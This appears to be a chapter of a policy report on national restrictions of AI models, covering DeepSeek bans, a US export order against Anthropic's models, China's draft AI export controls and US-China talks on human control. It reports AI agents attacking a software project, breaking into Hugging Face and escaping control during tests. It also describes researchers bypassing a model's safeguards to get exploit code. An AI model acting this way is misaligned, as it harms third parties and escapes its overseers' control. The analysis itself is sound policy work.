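Italy's order covers only what DeepSeek does with personal data, so it does not apply to a law firm in Milan that runs the downloaded weights in its own office. The firm is responsible for handling its clients' data lawfully.

The Australian state of Victoria made this distinction explicit when it adopted the federal ban. Its *Administrative Guideline* exempts open-source language models if their entire codebase can be inspected, they run locally on a government system and the agency has taken appropriate precautions. A Victorian department probably could not use a DeepSeek model on an American company's cloud service, because the ban includes products that DeepSeek supplies indirectly and the exemption requires a government system. The US Department of Energy is stricter because it also bans the model files.

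The condition about the codebase offers less protection than it seems to, because a model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, and nobody can find a backdoor or a political slant by reading billions of numbers. Anton Van den Hengel, an AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, argued in HR Career's report that people would already have found any unethical code in DeepSeek's open model. That is a good reason to doubt that the code contains ordinary spyware, but it doesn't rule out a problem in the weights.

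App blocks have not stopped the spread of DeepSeek's models, which have consistently been among the most used on platforms that host open models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. Most people who want a chatbot will never run their own copy, so blocking the app still keeps much of their data from reaching China, which is what a privacy regulator wants. It does little about slant or misuse, because a downloaded copy can still produce slanted answers and be misused.

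Malaysia's block on Grok couldn't stop someone abroad from using it to make a fake image of a Malaysian woman and posting it on X, where people in Malaysia could see it. The block was more useful as leverage. X had answered two formal notices by pointing to its reporting tools, but within two weeks of the block it told the regulator that it had installed new safeguards.

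## Why do the United States and China limit foreigners' access to their own models?

The US government has limited access to American models mainly because it fears that foreign governments and criminals will use them for hacking. Chinese officials also cite misuse and the need to keep AI under human control, but the export controls they proposed in October 2026 are better suited to keeping valuable technology in China. An American order stopped foreigners from using two models online, while China's proposal would leave online use unrestricted and control the export of the models themselves.

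### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

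On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave either model to anyone abroad, or to anyone in the United States who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

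Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). His concern was misuse by foreign governments rather than models disobeying their users.

The two sides disagreed about how bad the bypass was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi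 K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, the order did not keep this ability from Chinese military intelligence, which could get it from Moonshot, a Chinese company.

Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The government's best reply is that a bypass that works on a harmless task might, with more effort, work on a dangerous one. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global (2026)). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

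Politics may have played a part. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist.

### A new use of export law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The first allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second allows the Commerce Department to tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will get its product. Although the second power is tied to a list of countries, Lutnick used it to restrict foreigners from every country, including allies.

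It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer in Rotterdam who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, and the model's weights stay on the server. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have meant to control:

- **The weights.** Export law fits these best, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them.
- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled technology if they are necessary to develop or use a controlled hacking tool.
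- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted, and it has the weakest legal basis.

The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The government could argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. That reading of the rules seems right. But distillation is a more practical way of copying than the comparison with software suggests, if Chinese developers have used it on the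 scale that American security agencies allege.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

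In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department can restore the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal.

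The publicly known terms deal mainly with jailbreaks and malicious users. In the British tests a few weeks later, Mythos 5 attacked a public software project although nobody had jailbroken it, so a better filter would not have stopped it. If the June order had still been in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give UK AISI the model, and the testers might not have discovered the problem.

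### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

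GPT-5.6's staggered release was meant to let American intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The limits gave the government more time, but they did not separate users by nationality, since they shut out most Americans as well as most foreigners.

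OpenAI complied, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because the process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad. After more testing by CAISI, the company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that "No such permission is required or granted". But Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

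### From private meetings to a public proposal

China's commerce ministry was considering its own restrictions at the same time. In June and early July it led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both closed and open-weight models. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two people familiar with the talks said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests.

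A milder proposal followed on 16 October, when the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the country would ban exports of two kinds of AI technology: the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence and critical infrastructure.

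Other advanced models would fall into the restricted category. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the criteria include training with 10^26 operations, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency. The ministries have not specified which rankings count. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold. The earlier Kimi K2 was well below both numerical thresholds and would qualify only through its ranking.

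A top-ten test keeps up with progress better than a fixed number does, but a model can drop out of the controls once newer models overtake it. This makes sense for protecting China's current lead but less sense for preventing harm, since a model that can write malware can still do so after ten better ones appear (although defenders may have better tools by then).

### Where China draws the line

China's commerce ministry mainly asks whether restricted technology moves to another country. Suppose Moonshot builds a 3-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K3, and a Dutch freight company wants to use it.

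| How the company would get the model | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through Moonshot's app, website or API | Outside the export controls |
| Through Moonshot's own cloud servers in Europe | Controlled, but may qualify for automatic licensing |
| By downloading weights that Moonshot publishes | Publication may qualify for automatic licensing |
| By buying a private copy for its own server room | Moonshot would probably need an ordinary licence |
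| By downloading the older Kimi K3, already public | Outside the export controls |

Researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked for guidance on whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign companies' servers abroad, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes.

Leaving online access unrestricted is compatible with a fear of misuse. If a customer uses Moonshot's API for hacking, Moonshot can notice and close the account, and Beijing can order it to do so. The draft's treatment of open weights is harder to reconcile with that fear. Publishing a model makes it permanently available to hackers everywhere, yet the draft would make this easier than selling one copy to a Dutch freight company. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes automatic licensing for "eligible" exports, so officials could still make the most dangerous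 models ineligible.

### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The ministries accepted comments on the draft catalogue until 15 November. A separate duty to register certain transfers took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies when a Chinese company transfers ownership of covered technology abroad, licenses it for use overseas, or lets a foreign organisation gain control of it. The duty also covers deals that were already under way.

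On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so this was not the company's first permission to operate internationally. The registrations show that Chinese developers can still publish weights and that officials now expect to be told first. Registration is not evidence that anyone found the models safe, and it doesn't indicate what kind of model the government would block.

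Webster gives several reasons for Beijing to want open releases to continue. The releases win goodwill and investment for Chinese start-ups and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. US controls on advanced chips also make it hard for Chinese developers to serve many users while training their next models, but people who download the weights run the models on their own computers. Webster thinks the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could eventually persuade officials to restrict open weights. It had apparently not persuaded them by October, even though Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

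### Misuse, copying, advantage or control?

| | US order to Anthropic | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| What does it control? | All access by foreigners, including online use | Moving restricted technology abroad |
| Which models? | Two, by name | Any that meet its tests |
| Who decides? | The Commerce Department, by private letter | Two ministries, after public comment |
| Is misuse a stated reason? | Yes, by foreign military intelligence | Yes, including malware |
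| Is copying or losing an advantage? | Not in the published accounts of the letter | Yes, according to state media |
| Is loss of control? | No | Yes, but without a test for it |
| Status | Lifted on 30 June | Proposed, with registration in force |

China's commerce ministry said one aim of its proposal was "ensuring that AI remains under human control". None of the orders and bills against foreign models described earlier links loss of control so directly to a restriction on moving AI across borders. The ministries also want to prevent what EconoTimes translates as loss of control and improper spread of technology. Loss of control here could mean people losing control of an AI system, or China losing control of its inventions.

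The draft's tests fit the second meaning better. They measure a model's size, training and ranking, or the sensitivity of its data and use, and a model can score high on all of these and still stop when told to. The ministry's closest concern to loss of control is AI that autonomously writes and modifies malicious software, but its stated aim there is to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

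State media are more open about the commercial motive. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) want to stop core technologies from leaving the country and foreigners from "cherry-picking" the best of them. The draft controls also cover solar cells, which raise no concern about loss of control. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

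### Recall and dependence

After Anthropic withdrew its models in June, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. More immediately, losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, Axios reports. The 26 June exemption did little for allies because it restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while European hospitals and power companies still had to wait.

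The same episode is the best argument against open weights. When the government believed it had found a dangerous bypass, Anthropic could withdraw the model within hours, add a filter and put it back in less than three weeks. If Amazon's researchers had found an equally serious bypass in a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, Moonshot could have published a corrected version, but anyone with the old one could have kept it.

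The reply is that a developer's power to withdraw a model also gives the developer's government power over everyone who relies on that model. In June the United States used this power without warning, over a weakness that may have been trivial. It can do so again without meeting any published standard. A European government has no vote in these decisions and probably no practical way to appeal them.

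The argument about recall is stronger for a model that could give attackers a large new advantage, since one irreversible mistake could affect every country, including those that wanted independence. It is weak for a model that drafts emails, because the main risk to a business is losing the service. A government could therefore accept that the most dangerous models should stay closed and still object to how the United States controls them. It could ask for advance notice, published criteria and guaranteed access for people defending hospitals and power grids in allied countries.

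Businesses can prepare before any such agreement. Spencer Fane advises customers to make AI suppliers show that they can switch to another model if a government blocks the first. The Dutch freight company could fall back on a weaker open-weight model on its own machines, which would keep working whatever either government decided.

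## Can rival governments agree to keep AI under human control?

The United States and China both accept that people should stay in control of AI, but neither has agreed to limit its own models or to let the other check how it controls them. The closest they have come to a precise commitment concerns nuclear weapons.

### Bletchley and Lima

On 1 November 2023, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, including the United States and China, warned that misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together and to cooperate on policy where they could, but set no limits on the AI systems anyone could build.

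A year later, on 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. In separate accounts of the meeting, both governments affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers the decision to fire but not the advice that leads to it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, and a general with five minutes to decide believed the report and fired, a human would still have made the decision.

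Neither government can easily check whether the other keeps this promise. That matters less than it would for most promises, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war, even if the other breaks the promise.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks were to cover the risks of frontier models and tensions over the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two sides had held their first session by 24 September, when Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was rejecting such guardrails in public.

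Xi was then on a state visit to Washington, and afterwards each government published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use this term, which is Trump's, but it doesn't appear in the Chinese text. Neither government's entry on AI mentions human control.

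Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought such working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

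If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a call from Washington could have prevented retaliation. But OpenAI took a week after the break-in to realise that the agents were its own, and no federal law would have required it to tell the government. Beijing would also have needed some evidence, such as the agents' logs, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too.

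### Who said what in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not present this as a joint position.

| Statement | Who made it | Did the two sides put it in writing as an agreement? |
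|---|---|---|
| AI should always remain under human control | Xi | No, China's account attributes it to Xi alone |
| Some guardrails are needed | Trump | No |
| Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary | No |
| The two sides will draw up an action plan for their relations | Both, according to China | China's account records it, without mentioning AI |

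Even China's own English versions of Xi's words differ. In Xinhua's main report, Xi wants to guard against AI's "security risks", while the Xinhua report on the Chinese government's website has "safety risks". The Chinese word 安全 covers both. An American reader might take "security" to mean hackers and spies, and "safety" to mean an AI system that goes wrong by itself.

Trump said the leaders had agreed that "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). At the same summit, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the guardrails bind only the two countries or only their armed forces.

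Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These commitments differ, because a drone that picked out a single truck on its own during a battle would break the first but perhaps not the second. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

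Even a signed version would govern only how armed forces use AI. It would not cover agents like those that escaped in the summer, which belonged to companies running tests.

### The fear of holding back alone

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Both governments want to keep AI under control while staying ahead in its development.

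A simple game shows why this is hard to escape. Suppose the United States and China can each race or hold back, where holding back means delaying their riskiest models until they can show that people can stop those models. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. Each pair gives the United States' result first, then China's.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
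| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The 4 is debatable because winning the race may not be worth that much. A government that expected a rushed model to escape its control might value winning alone at only 2. It would then hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race, since 1 is better than 0.

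Checks can help even if neither government changes its mind about the value of winning. Suppose inspectors catch secret racing with probability *p*, early enough for the other country to start racing too, so that both get 1. A country that cheats while its rival holds back can then expect

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*

This is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its word whenever *p* is more than one-third.

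An honest country still runs a risk, because it gets 0 if its rival cheats and the inspectors miss it. If it puts the chance that its rival will hold back at *q*, holding back is the better choice when

*q* > (1 − *p*) ÷ 2*p*

*q* has to be above 50% if inspectors catch half of all cheating, but only above about 6% if they catch 90%. Good inspection can therefore replace most of the trust the two governments lack.

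Governments may not detect cheating on an agreement early enough to respond. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months of secret work might give one side a lead that the other can't close, even if it later discovers the cheating.

### What inspectors would have to see

Large training runs are the easiest part of an agreement to check. A run of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 chips about 96 days, if each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed. A data centre that size needs a lot of power and many traceable purchases, so a rival government has a fair chance of finding it.

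Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of it to check whether the recorded training produces those snapshots. Governments would also have to track who owns the chips, because otherwise a country could train a model on hidden ones.

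Better training methods weaken this scheme. If a developer can get the same ability from a tenth of the computing, it needs only 3,000 chips for the same 96 days, and those chips could be in a rented hall in a third country. The White House already alleges that Moonshot used banned chips in Thailand.

Shavit's method would also show only how a developer trained a model, not whether people can stop it. To check that, inspectors would have to test unreleased models and see how the company uses them internally. Washington seems unlikely to let Chinese inspectors do this while it accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. Beijing would presumably worry about spies too. It might be more realistic for the two countries to agree on tests, have their own institutes run them, and exchange the results. Each country would then have to trust the other's testers, though they could compare methods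 on models that are already public.

Open weights pose almost the opposite problem. If a country broke a promise not to publish a dangerous model, everyone would know within hours, so *p* in the game would be close to 1. But by then nobody could recall the copies. To check how people used the model after that, inspectors would have to watch everyone with enough hardware to run it.

An agreement on open weights would therefore have to take effect before publication. Developers could give the weights to both governments' testers some weeks in advance, and the testers could strip out the safeguards and retrain the model to see what it could then do. Some of the groundwork exists. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and China now makes its developers register certain open releases. But the two governments have not agreed on a standard for when a model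 is too dangerous to publish.

### The UN and the Shanghai organisation

A neutral inspector would avoid some of these problems, but nobody has created one. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to summarise research on AI, along with a regular dialogue between governments. The panel could give rivals a shared account of the evidence on loss of control, but it can't inspect laboratories and its mandate excludes military uses. The following month the White House's Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

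Chinese diplomats have been more willing to raise the subject at the UN. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy UN representative, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times. China also leads the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. At the July conference there, 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China, according to Asia Times (2026). China could use these ties to spread common rules for monitoring and stopping AI agents. It could hardly use them to reassure Washington about Chinese developers, because an inspection body led by China wouldn't be neutral.

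### Do safety warnings serve rivalry?

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the calls to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic.

The suspicion has some basis. American developers are ahead, so a slowdown that kept everyone at their current level would preserve their lead. Anthropic also refuses to serve companies that are mostly Chinese-owned. But it has argued for independent monitors inside AI companies, which would constrain Anthropic itself. The summer's break-ins also involved its own models, and a British government institute documented some of the worst behaviour. Anthropic would have had little reason to choose that evidence if it were inventing a danger to hold back China.

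Chatham House, a British think tank, treated the warning as serious in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (September 2026) but opposed using it to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry. This seems the most useful way to approach the dispute, because a warning can be both true and convenient. It also suggests judging each proposal by whom it restrains. A rule requiring every frontier developer to prove it can stop its models would burden the American leaders at least as much as their rivals. Denying China chips, if that is the only measure, would restrain only China and make American models no easier to stop.

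The Trump administration rejects Anthropic's warning more than it exploits it. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Bessent linked "dangerous" Chinese models to cyberattacks and wants American laboratories to keep their lead in response. This makes it hard to see the warning as a tool of American policy. It also gives Beijing little reason to expect American restraint, and Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times read even Washington's interest in talks as a sign that it feared falling behind.

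Bessent's argument is strongest when the threat is a hostile user, because better American models can help defenders find and fix flaws before an attacker does. It is much weaker for loss of control, because the United States had the lead in July and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.
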